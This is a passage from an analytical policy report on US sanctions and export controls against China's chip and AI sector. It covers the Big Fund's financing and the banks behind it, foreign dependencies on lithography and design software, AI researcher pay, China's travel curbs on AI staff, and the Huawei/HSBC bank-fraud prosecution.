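It is harder to say how much of this output the funds caused. SMIC's operations generated 20.1 billion yuan of cash in 2025, less than half of the 42.1 billion it spent on investment, so it still needed outside capital. CXMT has depended on such capital even more. It lost 21.1 billion yuan between 2023 and 2025 while spending 185.2 billion on research and equipment, and the city of Hefei had financed about 80 percent of its first memory project, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Few commercial lenders would have accepted such losses. But export controls also helped these companies by removing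 foreign competitors, and high memory prices have since made CXMT profitable enough to pay for much of its own expansion.

### Waste and corruption

In July 2022, Chinese anti-corruption investigators announced inquiries into Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's chief executive, and Lu Jun, a former head of the company that manages its investments. Caixin Global's *China piles $47.5 billion into Big Fund III to boost chip development* (2024) describes Phase III as a reset after these and other investigations. In May 2025, a court gave Zhao Weiguo, former chairman of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, a suspended death sentence for corruption. Unigroup, which had defaulted on its bonds in 2020, owns 0.1 percent of Phase I through one of its companies.

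The best-known failure, Wuhan Hongxin, involved local money. The company announced a 128 billion yuan chip factory but ran out of cash and never produced a commercial chip. It had pledged a Dutch lithography machine to a local bank as collateral for a loan of about 580 million yuan. Local authorities took the company over in 2020. In March 2025, *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of newly built data-center computing capacity was unused.

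These cases don't show how much money was wasted in total, and Phase I looks profitable on paper. Its unaudited accounts in SMIC's report show a net profit of 26.6 billion yuan in 2024 and net assets of 198.3 billion, well above the 138.7 billion it raised. Part of the gain probably reflects high prices for Chinese chip shares. The corruption cases have not stopped the government from raising more money, and losing yuan on a bad investment does not make a fund easier for foreign governments to sanction.

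### Foreign machines, software and memory

The funds need some things that are sold only abroad. In Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, Zhang Xiaorong, a technology analyst in Beijing, named lithography machines, chip-design software and high-end materials as the weak points. He said Chinese alternatives exist for many other products but perform less well.

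The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. China still accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025. Chinese factories make Ascend chips with older ASML machines, which need spare parts, software updates and visiting engineers. The factories pay for this maintenance repeatedly, so blocking the payments would eventually stop production. The payments would probably move in euros through European banks and would not automatically pass through a New York bank. The Dutch government could end the maintenance without involving the banks by refusing ASML a license.

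Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for software used to design advanced chips. Customers generally pay for time-limited licenses. In May 2025, BIS told the three companies to stop supplying China without an export license, but withdrew the order about six weeks later as part of a trade truce. The companies could cut off customers themselves, although unlicensed copies would keep working.

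AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of it, and the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would use memory of its own design. Global Times' *China's CXMT to invest 18b yuan in DRAM R&D and testing capacity* lists the types of memory that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, mass-produces. They are for computers, servers and phones, and do not include high-bandwidth memory. CXMT is spending heavily on research, which could narrow this gap.

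Offshore listings are more exposed to sanctions. SMIC is registered in the Cayman Islands, and Hong Kong's clearing house held 56 percent of its shares on behalf of investors in late 2025. As with Tencent's dollar notes, a blocking order would mainly hurt investors, because SMIC has already raised the money. It could raise more in Shanghai, where CXMT sold 6.69 billion new shares in July 2026 at 8.66 yuan each. CXMT's prospectus notice (2026) lists six lead underwriters, all Chinese.

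### Should Washington threaten the banks that own the Big Fund?

The banks have far more to lose in dollars than the chip companies do. Five of the six banks in Phase III were on the Financial Stability Board's 2025 list of banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. ICBC has a New York branch and has issued preference shares in dollars. Its 21.5 billion yuan pledge to Phase III is about 0.04 percent of its assets, which exceed 50 trillion yuan. If it were free to choose, ICBC would give up that stake to keep its dollar business. People who favor threatening the banks with sanctions can also point out that the same few banks finance the fund, the factories and the data centers, so pressure on them would affect every stage of yuan financing.

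Opponents doubt that any president would carry out the threat. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group, Charlie Vest and Agatha Kratz estimated that sanctions on China's largest banks in a Taiwan crisis would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at immediate risk. A ransomware attack in November 2023 showed some of these connections on a small scale, when it left ICBC's New York brokerage, which settles trades in US government bonds, temporarily owing Bank of New York Mellon $9 billion. China could also retaliate. A much milder US rule extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already restricted. Washington suspended it for a year in November 2025, in a truce under which Beijing postponed new controls on rare earths.

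The opponents have the better argument about AI chips. A bank that lost its New York account could still lend yuan to a chip factory, so the sanction would work only if the fear of it persuaded Beijing to change its policy. The banks cannot change that policy on their own, because the state controls them and chose the investment. If they did withdraw from Phase III, the government would need to replace 114 billion yuan over ten years. In September 2026, it was prepared to organize more than twice that amount for new shares in two banks.

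OFAC could take a smaller step and block the Big Fund itself. That threat would be more credible, but it would affect few other companies. Phase I reported only one direct holding large enough to trigger the 50 percent rule, an investment company in Shanghai. The fund's stake in SMIC is far below half, so SMIC could keep buying Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals unless OFAC listed it separately.

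## Paying AI researchers, and whether sanctions can reach them

AI companies pay their best researchers partly in shares. A researcher at a leading American developer often earns far more from shares than from a monthly salary, but may have to wait years to turn them into cash.

### What top researchers earn

OpenAI must report the base pay of its foreign hires to the US government. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* reports that these filings list research scientists at $245,000 to $685,000 a year. Employees also received shares worth an average of $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited in Wilkins' *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*. For about 4,000 employees, that is roughly $6 billion.

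Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock compensation in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier. Most of its newer share awards vest over four years and also depend on the company going public (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*). Staff can sometimes sell sooner, as in April 2026, when current and former employees were among the shareholders who could sell in a $4.66 billion buyback, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

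The largest individual offers came from Meta in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making very large offers, reportedly with signing bonuses of up to $100 million. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay (Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026)). Meta also offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion if Meta's shares did very well. He refused it, joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving (iFeng's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026)).

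Pay in China is lower and harder to verify. A headhunter put the best offers to new PhDs from leading universities at 8 million to 9 million yuan a year (about $1.2 million to $1.3 million) and ordinary offers at 2 million to 3 million yuan. The companies have not confirmed these figures, and Huxiu treats them only as a rough guide.

A company can also buy a start-up mainly for its staff. In June 2025, Meta spent about $14 billion on a stake in the data-labeling company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. That December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, an AI-agent company with Chinese founders, for about $2 billion.

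Governments pay for researchers too. Academic grants cover students, equipment and part of a scientist's salary. China's Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered scientists abroad a lump sum, a salary and research money to work in China. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor program, Qiming, recruited chip specialists and offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan plus help buying a home.

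### Who can see the pay, and what stopping it would do

A researcher's own government usually has good records of their pay. American employers report each worker's wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and Chinese employers withhold income tax for China's tax authority. But if a developer in Hangzhou pays a Chinese researcher in yuan, the money moves between two Chinese accounts, and no foreign bank or tax office learns of it.

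American citizens in China are an exception. They owe US tax returns wherever they live, and must report foreign accounts to FinCEN if the accounts together hold more than $10,000. These rules depend on honest reporting. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a Thousand Talents contract under which Wuhan University of Technology agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month. The university paid him partly in cash and partly into a Chinese bank account, and he left the income off his tax returns for 2013 and 2014. Prosecutors did not charge him until 2020. In December 2021, a jury convicted him of tax offenses, failing to report the account, and lying to investigators about the Thousand Talents program.

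Even if an enforcer found a researcher's salary payment in time to stop it, the employer's chips would keep running. The employer could pay through another bank, and most researchers could manage for a month or two without pay. Shares are harder to replace than salaries. If OFAC blocked a publicly traded AI developer, Americans could no longer buy its stock, which would probably make its employees' shares worth less. But SenseTime sold its shares without American buyers in 2021, and a Chinese developer could do the same in Shanghai or Hong Kong.

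Buying a whole company is much easier to see and stop, because it involves one large payment, lawyers on both sides and often a public announcement.

### American rules on who may help

The EAR restrict what Americans may do as well as what they may ship. The main provision is section 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. The term covers citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, refugees and people with asylum, American companies, and anyone in the United States.

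For years the section applied only to help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons*. BIS widened it in March 2021, and it now also covers military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Without a license, an American may not perform "any contract, service, or employment" that he knows may assist one of these activities. Financing counts as assistance. An American therefore needs a license to knowingly train a model for Chinese military intelligence or arrange a loan for its servers.

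BIS applied the section to chip factories in October 2022. The new restriction stopped Americans from helping to supply or service equipment for advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment itself fell outside US export rules. The effect was immediate:

- ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.
- The American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory.
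- Yangtze Memory asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, according to the *Financial Times*.

*The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. One was Gerald Yin, founder of the equipment maker AMEC. He stayed at the company. Its earlier annual reports had listed him as American, but the report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen.

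The chip restriction is narrower than these reactions suggest. It applies to people who authorize the shipment of covered items, deliver them or service them. It exempts published information, fundamental research, and clerical work such as preparing financial documents. It also exempts people who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority. ASML's American staff can use this exemption, but an American doing restricted work at a Chinese equipment maker would need a license, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

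None of this stops an American from taking an ordinary job at a Chinese AI company. BIS warned in May 2025 that a US person could need a license to help train a model for a Chinese company, but only if the person knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. In July 2024, BIS had proposed extending section 744.6 to ordinary armed forces and some foreign security services, but the text in force in August 2026 did not include that change.

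### Blocked employers and the exemption for information

If OFAC blocked a Chinese AI company, the ban on Americans would be much wider. They could not work for the company in any role without a license, because their labor would be a service to a blocked party. A Chinese or French employee working outside the United States would not normally break US law, but OFAC could sanction that employee for supporting the company.

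The threat of sanctions can lead staff to quit even when their employer is not on the list. In February 2025, the United States imposed blocking sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. By May, six senior officials had left the court over concerns about sanctions, according to the Associated Press. That July, a federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the sanctions against two Americans who advised the prosecutor's office, because their advice was protected speech.

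American AI researchers might also rely on the exemption for "information or informational materials" that helped TikTok in court. Congress added it to IEEPA in 1988 and widened it in 1994, mainly so that presidents could not use embargoes to stop trade in books, films and news. OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. Its Iran regulations exempt material that already exists when the parties make their deal, but not material created or substantially altered afterward. In 2003 OFAC told the IEEE, a society of engineers, that editing papers by Iranian authors required a license. Publishers sued, and in December 2004 OFAC issued a general license for ordinary publishing.

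As OFAC reads the exemption, an American could probably send a blocked Chinese company a finished research paper, but could not accept a salary from it to write a new one. It is less clear how the exemption would apply to trained models. Weights a developer has already published look more like a book than a service, but no court has ruled on them, and the exemption does not cover some export-controlled information.

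### How China keeps its researchers at home

China has relied more on controlling travel and company sales than on stopping pay. In 2025, the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any foreign travel, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. In September 2026, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval.

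Meta's purchase of Manus led to China's strongest action. Manus had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, but some of its affiliates were still registered in China. In March 2026, officials summoned two of its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and barred them from leaving the country (*Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, The Straits Times). In April, China ordered Meta to undo the deal. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August, Manus announced that it was independent again (*'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*, Stanciuc, 2026).

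US lawmakers, worried about money going the other way, had questioned an earlier investment in Manus by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Neither government needed to search bank records to learn of these deals.

CISTEC, a Japanese organization that advises companies on export controls, believes that a regulation that took effect on September 15, 2026 gave such exit bans a firmer legal basis. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if he has violated export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless this might affect national security or a criminal investigation (Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and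 Entry Administration* (2026)).

The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) note that the article requires a violation, so officials cannot use it against someone merely for working in AI, but they advise companies to take care when employees join a competitor abroad. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, was more cautious, telling AFP that China can define security offenses vaguely and that outsiders will learn how it uses the rules only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). The approvals that Bloomberg described for AI staff and their families appear to operate separately from the regulation, and nobody has published their criteria.

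In October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the core technology of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on "important data", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Open-source technology would be exempt. An interim rule already requires companies to register before a foreign owner takes control of any listed technology (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)). The ministry could now learn of a sale like that of Manus before the buyer pays.

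### Do restrictions drive talent away?

Critics say such measures punish people for their nationality or employer and encourage the most valuable ones to choose the other side. There is some evidence for this. Yin kept his Chinese company and gave up his American citizenship. Lieber, whose sentence included six months of house arrest, took a post at a Tsinghua University campus in Shenzhen in 2025. After the Justice Department's China Initiative, which prosecuted several academics over links to China, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States. They reported in 2023 that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. However, people who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer the survey, and those who thought about leaving may not go.

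China's controls could backfire in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* argues that the controls may discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning and prompt ambitious engineers to leave before they become important enough to restrict.

Supporters reply that a few specialists can matter more than any amount of money. Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC engineer, became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. Three years later he submitted a resignation letter, though he ended up staying. In it he wrote that he and some 2,000 engineers had taken the company through five generations of chip technology, down to 7 nanometers. In AI, a headhunter's 8-million-yuan recruit would cost Tencent less than a five-thousandth of the 52.78 billion yuan it invested in a single quarter. Headhunters quoted by Huxiu estimate that a top researcher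 can save tens of millions on computing by improving how a company trains its models.

The reply makes a persuasive case that researchers are valuable, but it supports controlling where they work rather than how they are paid. A company that gains so much from one researcher will find a way to pay. American restrictions also reach only some of the specialists who matter. Liang, for example, is Taiwanese. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution. Many of that quarter had presumably never been American citizens or permanent residents.

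Companies can also lose many specialists and keep developing models. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures in Huxiu, and it still released competitive models in 2026. A Chinese developer cut off from American staff would have fewer people to choose from, but it could still recruit from Chinese universities.

The chip restriction of 2022 had a visible effect because Americans held senior jobs in Chinese chip companies and serviced the companies' machines. To stop someone like Liang, Washington would have needed Taiwan's help. In 2022, five years after he joined SMIC, Taiwan tightened its law so that people working on core technologies with government funding need approval to travel to China.

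## Bank records as evidence in the Huawei and HSBC case

A government that fails to stop a payment can still use the bank's record of it in court. US prosecutors did this in their case against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that now also designs AI chips. They accused Huawei of lying to its banks about a business in Iran and used bank records to show what it had hidden. Huawei's chief financial officer gave one of those banks false assurances in 2013. A New York jury convicted the company in November 2026.

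### Skycom's payments

Skycom Tech was a Hong Kong company that worked mainly for telecoms operators in Iran. A Huawei subsidiary owned it until November 2007, then transferred the shares to Canicula Holdings, which Huawei also controlled. Skycom's country manager was a Huawei employee, and its staff used huawei.com email addresses. Meng Wanzhou, a daughter of Huawei's founder, sat on Skycom's board from February 2008 to April 2009 and has been Huawei's chief financial officer since 2010. She later accepted these facts in a statement attached to her *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice.

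According to the statement, Skycom made about $100 million in dollar transactions that cleared through the United States between 2010 and 2014. The statement does not name the bank that handled them, but The Nation's *Meng Wanzhou can return to China, admits helping Huawei conceal dealings* notes that other court proceedings identified it as HSBC, a British bank with much of its business in Asia. Skycom paid at least $7.5 million of the money to a British staffing company for engineers in Iran, in about 80 transfers averaging $94,000.

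US sanctions barred New York clearing banks from serving Skycom's Iranian business. But a bank clearing Skycom's payment would have seen a Hong Kong company paying a British recruitment firm, and neither company's name indicated a link to Iran.

### The Reuters reports and the Hong Kong meeting

In December 2012, Reuters reported that Skycom had offered to sell embargoed Hewlett-Packard equipment to Iran's largest mobile-phone operator. Huawei called Skycom one of its "major local partners" and said its own business in Iran was lawful. In January 2013, Reuters reported that Meng had sat on Skycom's board.

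When HSBC and other banks asked Huawei to explain, Huawei employees told them that Skycom was only a local partner and had not used its accounts at the banks for Iranian business. On August 22, 2013, Meng met a senior HSBC executive in Hong Kong and gave a PowerPoint presentation through an interpreter. She said that Huawei had "sold all its shares in Skycom" but did not mention that Huawei controlled the buyer. HSBC asked for an English version, and Meng had a paper copy delivered in September.

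HSBC and Standard Chartered both kept Huawei as a client after it denied press reports about Iran (MLex, *HSBC, StanChart kept Huawei as client after it denied Iran reports*). Thirteen years later, a former HSBC executive told the jury that Meng's assurances had led him to think the Iranian business was aboveboard (Bishop 2026, *Ex-HSBC Exec Tells Jury Huawei CFO Vouched For Iran Biz*). Although the banks held the accounts, they questioned Huawei only after journalists had exposed the Iran connection, and then they largely took its word.

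### HSBC's settlement and its records

In December 2012, HSBC agreed to pay US authorities about $1.9 billion for letting Mexican drug money through its accounts and hiding transactions that involved Iran and other sanctioned countries. The Justice Department suspended its prosecution of HSBC for five years. In return, HSBC accepted an independent monitor and promised to help investigators. The South China Morning Post's *No crime and no punishment as Meng Wanzhou admits wrongdoing without guilt* contrasts this promise with Meng's later agreement, which did not require her to cooperate.

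In 2016, HSBC noticed that Huawei was using agencies to make dollar payments to staff and contractors in sanctioned countries. Ralph Nash, then a compliance executive at HSBC, told the jury that the bank asked Huawei to sign a promise to stop. The two sides argued over the wording, and Huawei did not sign until mid-2017. Around the same time, HSBC's senior managers decided to drop Huawei as a client, according to UDN.

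Reuters reported in 2019 that HSBC had reviewed the Huawei accounts from late 2016 and presented its findings to the Justice Department during 2017. HSBC replied that it had handed over information only in response to formal demands, such as subpoenas, or under its agreement with the department. It later added that the American investigation of Huawei had begun before the bank became involved. Either way, HSBC had a strong incentive to cooperate and to show that Huawei had deceived it. The bank told Huawei of its decision on August 11, 2017, four months before its agreement with the department expired.

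HSBC expected to need about two years to end its relationship with Huawei because it had loans and guarantees that it could not cancel immediately. Some of the guarantees ran until 2039. HSBC's American branch also continued to clear dollar payments that Huawei made through other banks, although Nash had no reason to think those payments involved Iran.

HSBC also did not warn its competitors. Its policy was to decline to comment if another bank asked why Huawei had left. Christopher Kramme, then a manager at BNP Paribas, met Huawei staff in Paris that November and left believing that Huawei was choosing to move its business from HSBC. He testified that learning the truth would have been very valuable to his bank. Huawei therefore kept its access to dollars despite losing one of its main banks.

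### An arrest in Vancouver and two in China

A US court issued a warrant for Meng in August 2018. On December 1, Canadian police arrested her at Vancouver airport, where she was changing planes. Nine days later, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor. Western officials called this "hostage diplomacy", while Beijing denied that the cases were connected.

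Meng fought extradition for almost three years while on bail in her own house in Vancouver. In September 2021, she pleaded not guilty by video but agreed that the statement of facts was accurate, and the Justice Department withdrew its extradition request. She flew home the same day, and China released Kovrig and Spavor after more than 1,000 days in detention. Prosecutors permanently dropped the charges in December 2022 because she had kept to the agreement, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *US drops charges against Huawei exec Meng Wanzhou* (2022).

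Meng, Huawei's chief financial officer, was never convicted, but her arrest led to a written admission that prosecutors later used against the company. Canada had arrested her at the request of the United States, and China detained two Canadians in apparent retaliation.

### Why lying to a bank was the crime

Prosecutors charged violations of sanctions, but they also charged bank fraud and wire fraud. Under US law, a company commits bank fraud if it deceives a bank to obtain money or property in the bank's control. Wire fraud is a similar offense that uses electronic messages across state or national borders. The prosecutors' argument linked a conversation in Hong Kong to the United States in four steps:

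1. Meng told an HSBC executive that Huawei did not control Skycom.
2. HSBC kept Huawei as a customer and continued to provide credit and move its dollars.
3. HSBC's American subsidiary cleared dollar payments in New York.
4. When those payments served business in Iran, the subsidiary was providing a service that US sanctions prohibited, and HSBC risked a heavy fine.

When Meng signed her agreement, Kenneth Polite, who ran the Justice Department's Criminal Division, argued that anyone who uses the US financial system must give banks truthful information about their business (U.S. Department of Justice's *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution*).

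Charging Meng with fraud helped the extradition request. Canada could send her to the United States only if her conduct would also have been a crime in Canada, and Canada had lifted most of its own Iran sanctions in 2016. Her lawyers argued that the fraud charge was really a sanctions case. In May 2020, Justice Heather Holmes of the British Columbia Supreme Court disagreed. Fraud in Canada requires dishonesty and a "deprivation", which can be merely a risk of loss, according to Lawfare. Holmes found that the essence of the case was false statements to a banker, and that American sanctions mattered only because they explained why those statements put HSBC at risk, according to Courthouse News.

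Prosecutors also had ten years to bring a bank fraud charge, while the limit for sanctions violations was five years until Congress doubled it in 2024.

#### The objection from international law

William Dodge, an American law professor whom Meng's lawyers retained as an expert, argued that the dollar payments were too weak a link to the United States. Dodge (2020) explains in *Affidavit of Professor William S. Dodge* that international law requires a "genuine connection" between a country and the conduct it regulates. Meng was not American, and she spoke to a foreign bank outside the United States. The only remaining basis for a connection was that her words had caused a substantial effect inside the country.

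In Dodge's view, a customer does not cause a payment to pass through New York if the bank decides where to clear it. HSBC could have cleared the payments in Hong Kong, where it is the settlement bank for a dollar clearing system. He also doubted that clearing counted as a substantial effect when the money started and finished abroad. He added that a country could not create jurisdiction by banning a transaction and then citing a breach of its own ban.

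Dodge's argument has had little success in American courts, and he acknowledged that they had upheld the prosecution of foreigners who knowingly caused banned transactions in the United States. Prosecutors had used bank fraud charges this way before. In January 2018, a New York jury convicted Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a manager at the Turkish state bank Halkbank, of bank fraud and sanctions offenses over Iranian oil money (Courthouse News' *NY Jury Convicts Turkish Banker in Sanctions Case* (2018)). Midpage's *United States v. Guanghua* (2025) summarizes a later case about a man who allegedly routed dollar payments through US banks for North Korea.

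Huawei raised the same objection in Brooklyn. In July 2025, Judge Ann Donnelly refused to dismiss 13 of the 16 charges then pending, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei* (2025). She treated the reach of US law as mainly a question for trial, but found that the indictment described a sufficiently domestic crime because it alleged harm to Americans through US subsidiaries and dollar clearing (American Banker's *Judge clears way for Huawei bank fraud trial*).

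Two Supreme Court decisions could affect an appeal. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the court ruled that depriving someone of useful information is not by itself wire fraud. That helps Huawei if the banks were deprived only of accurate information about Skycom. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), however, the court held that a person can commit wire fraud by using an important lie to obtain a deal, even without intending to cause the other side a financial loss. Prosecutors can point to the credit that Huawei obtained.

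### The trial and the defense

The trial began in September 2026. Prosecutors called more than 60 witnesses and the defense called 15, according to The Standard (2026). Meng did not testify, but a former FBI agent read her statement to the jury (MLex's *US jury hears Huawei finance chief's bank fraud admission at company's trial*). Her agreement had established only that prosecutors could use the statement against her, but in June the court had allowed them to use it against Huawei too.

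Bank records showed that Skycom sent Huawei's group about $95.9 million through US correspondent banks between 2012 and 2014, while Huawei sent Skycom only $5 million. In 2014, for example, Iran's largest mobile operator paid Skycom about $11.77 million. Skycom passed nearly the same sum to Huawei within days, and Huawei sent $5 million of it to Futurewei, its American research subsidiary. JPMorgan or Citibank in New York handled every step, according to UDN.

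The witness who traced the money assumed that the last dollars to enter an account were the first to leave. Suppose Skycom already had $10 million from other customers when the $11.77 million arrived, and it then sent Huawei $11.7 million. Under the witness's method, all the money sent to Huawei was Iranian, but only $1.7 million of it would be if the oldest money left first. The matching amounts and dates make his assumption reasonable for this payment, but the method is less reliable when many customers' money passes through an account.

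Prosecutors used company documents, Meng's statement and witnesses as evidence of who ran Skycom and what it did in Iran, because bank records could not show this. Judge Donnelly closed the courtroom while three Iranians testified because she feared that their government might retaliate if it recognized them.

Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, argued that the banks all knew Huawei operated in Iran, accepted the risk and competed for its business (The Business Times' *Huawei says US put ‘sinister spin’ on business activities*). The defense showed jurors many documents to support this (Bishop, 2026, *Huawei's Iran Dealings Were No Secret To Banks, Jury Hears*). Some testimony from prosecution witnesses also helped the defense. Nash agreed that HSBC staff had kept marketing products to Huawei until the August 2017 meeting, and Kramme acknowledged that BNP Paribas had held a "BNP Bank Day" for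 the company.

The evidence shows that the banks wanted Huawei's business and were slow to ask questions. But a bank could know that Huawei sold equipment in Iran without knowing that Huawei controlled Skycom, or that Skycom's Iranian money was passing through the bank's own accounts. Prosecutors also had to prove only that the lie could have influenced a bank's decision, not that the banks had relied on it.

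On November 24, the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of conspiring to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that Huawei had operated as a criminal enterprise. Jurors also convicted the Chinese subsidiary Huawei Device and the US subsidiaries Futurewei and Huawei Device USA. In a statement summarized in Business Standard's *Huawei convicted in US of aiding Iran, bank fraud*, the Justice Department said Huawei's lies helped it obtain billions of dollars from banks. The department also accused Huawei of supplying Iran with surveillance cameras that the authorities used to monitor protests.

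Donnelly will sentence the companies on September 14, 2027, and Huawei expects to appeal. It called the charges on which it was convicted "without legal or factual merit", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US jury convicts Huawei in fraud and trade secrets case*.

### What the prosecution changed

The payments had served their purpose long before the verdict, which came more than 13 years after Meng's presentation. Skycom no longer existed by 2017, a year before the first indictment. A long case may also end without a verdict. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026)).

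Huawei could still have to pay billions of dollars, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026). Its 2024 revenue was 862 billion yuan (about $118 billion), so a $2 billion penalty would equal about six days of sales. The Justice Department would need to find assets it could seize, and most of Huawei's business is outside the United States. Heberlig thinks the racketeering acquittal could reduce the penalty.

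Experts told Reuters that the case did not undermine Huawei's business. In the years before the verdict, the company became the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia in AI chips. It expanded into chipmaking even though US restrictions had sharply reduced its access to American technology (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*).

The export restrictions did more immediate damage to Huawei than the prosecution did. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in May 2019 and tightened the rules in 2020, which cut off its supply of advanced chips from TSMC. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, although the sale of its Honor phone business accounted for part of the drop.

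The prosecution may have had more influence on other companies' behavior. It showed that an executive who misleads a bank in Hong Kong can face arrest in a third country. No one has measured how many companies changed what they told their banks as a result, and some may have moved to banks that asked fewer questions.

### If the customer were buying AI chips

An AI chip buyer could choose a bank very different from HSBC, such as ICBC. In early 2019, soon after the Justice Department announced its charges against Huawei, compliance staff and senior managers at ICBC's London branch agreed to suspend dealings with Huawei until it answered their questions. Huawei instead asked for all the money in its British subsidiary's account. ICBC's head office in Beijing approved the request, and on Saturday, February 2, nine employees came in to send $1.3 billion to Shenzhen.

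The money-laundering reporting officer at ICBC's London branch investigated and recommended closer checks. Fifteen minutes later, the general manager passed on Beijing's instruction to continue doing business with Huawei. HK01's *華為遭美起訴、孟晚舟被捕後急調13億美元 工行倫敦合規內幕曝光* takes this account from an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, based on leaked ICBC records. The journalists did not allege that the transfer was illegal, but compliance staff had noticed the risk and could not hold the money.

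Chinese law also makes it harder to obtain records. A 2018 law on international criminal assistance forbids anyone in China from giving evidence to foreign authorities without Beijing's approval. The Data Security Law of 2021 extends the approval requirement to any data stored in China that a foreign court or law-enforcement agency requests, with fines of up to 5 million yuan for serious breaches. HSBC shared its findings before either law existed. Hong Kong has its own legal system, so the laws do not automatically cover records there, but HSBC faced political pressure over its cooperation. In 2020, Chinese state media accused it of framing Huawei.

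American courts do not accept Chinese limits on sharing bank records as a complete excuse for refusing a subpoena. In 2019, an appeals court in Washington upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records about a suspected North Korean front company. Each bank faced a fine of $50,000 a day. A bank with dollar business also has reason to fear losing its US correspondent account if it refuses a subpoena, but carrying out that threat might mean cutting off a major Chinese bank over one customer's records. If a developer paid in yuan through a bank with no US account, prosecutors would have little to threaten that bank with.

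Arresting an executive would be harder too. Meng was arrested while traveling through Canada, which has an extradition treaty with the United States, and Chinese executives now know that risk. China's travel approvals for AI staff may also keep some of them from visiting such countries, whatever the policy's purpose.

The legal argument would also change in a case about AI chips. Meng's statements put HSBC at risk because OFAC can fine a bank even if its customer deceived it. No such OFAC sanctions cover AI chips bound for China, and General Prohibition 10 requires knowledge of a violation, so a bank that believed its customer would have much less to fear. A Canadian judge who followed Holmes's reasoning might ask what the bank stood to lose. Prosecutors could avoid that question by charging the defendant with lying to the chip seller, as in Operation Gatekeeper.

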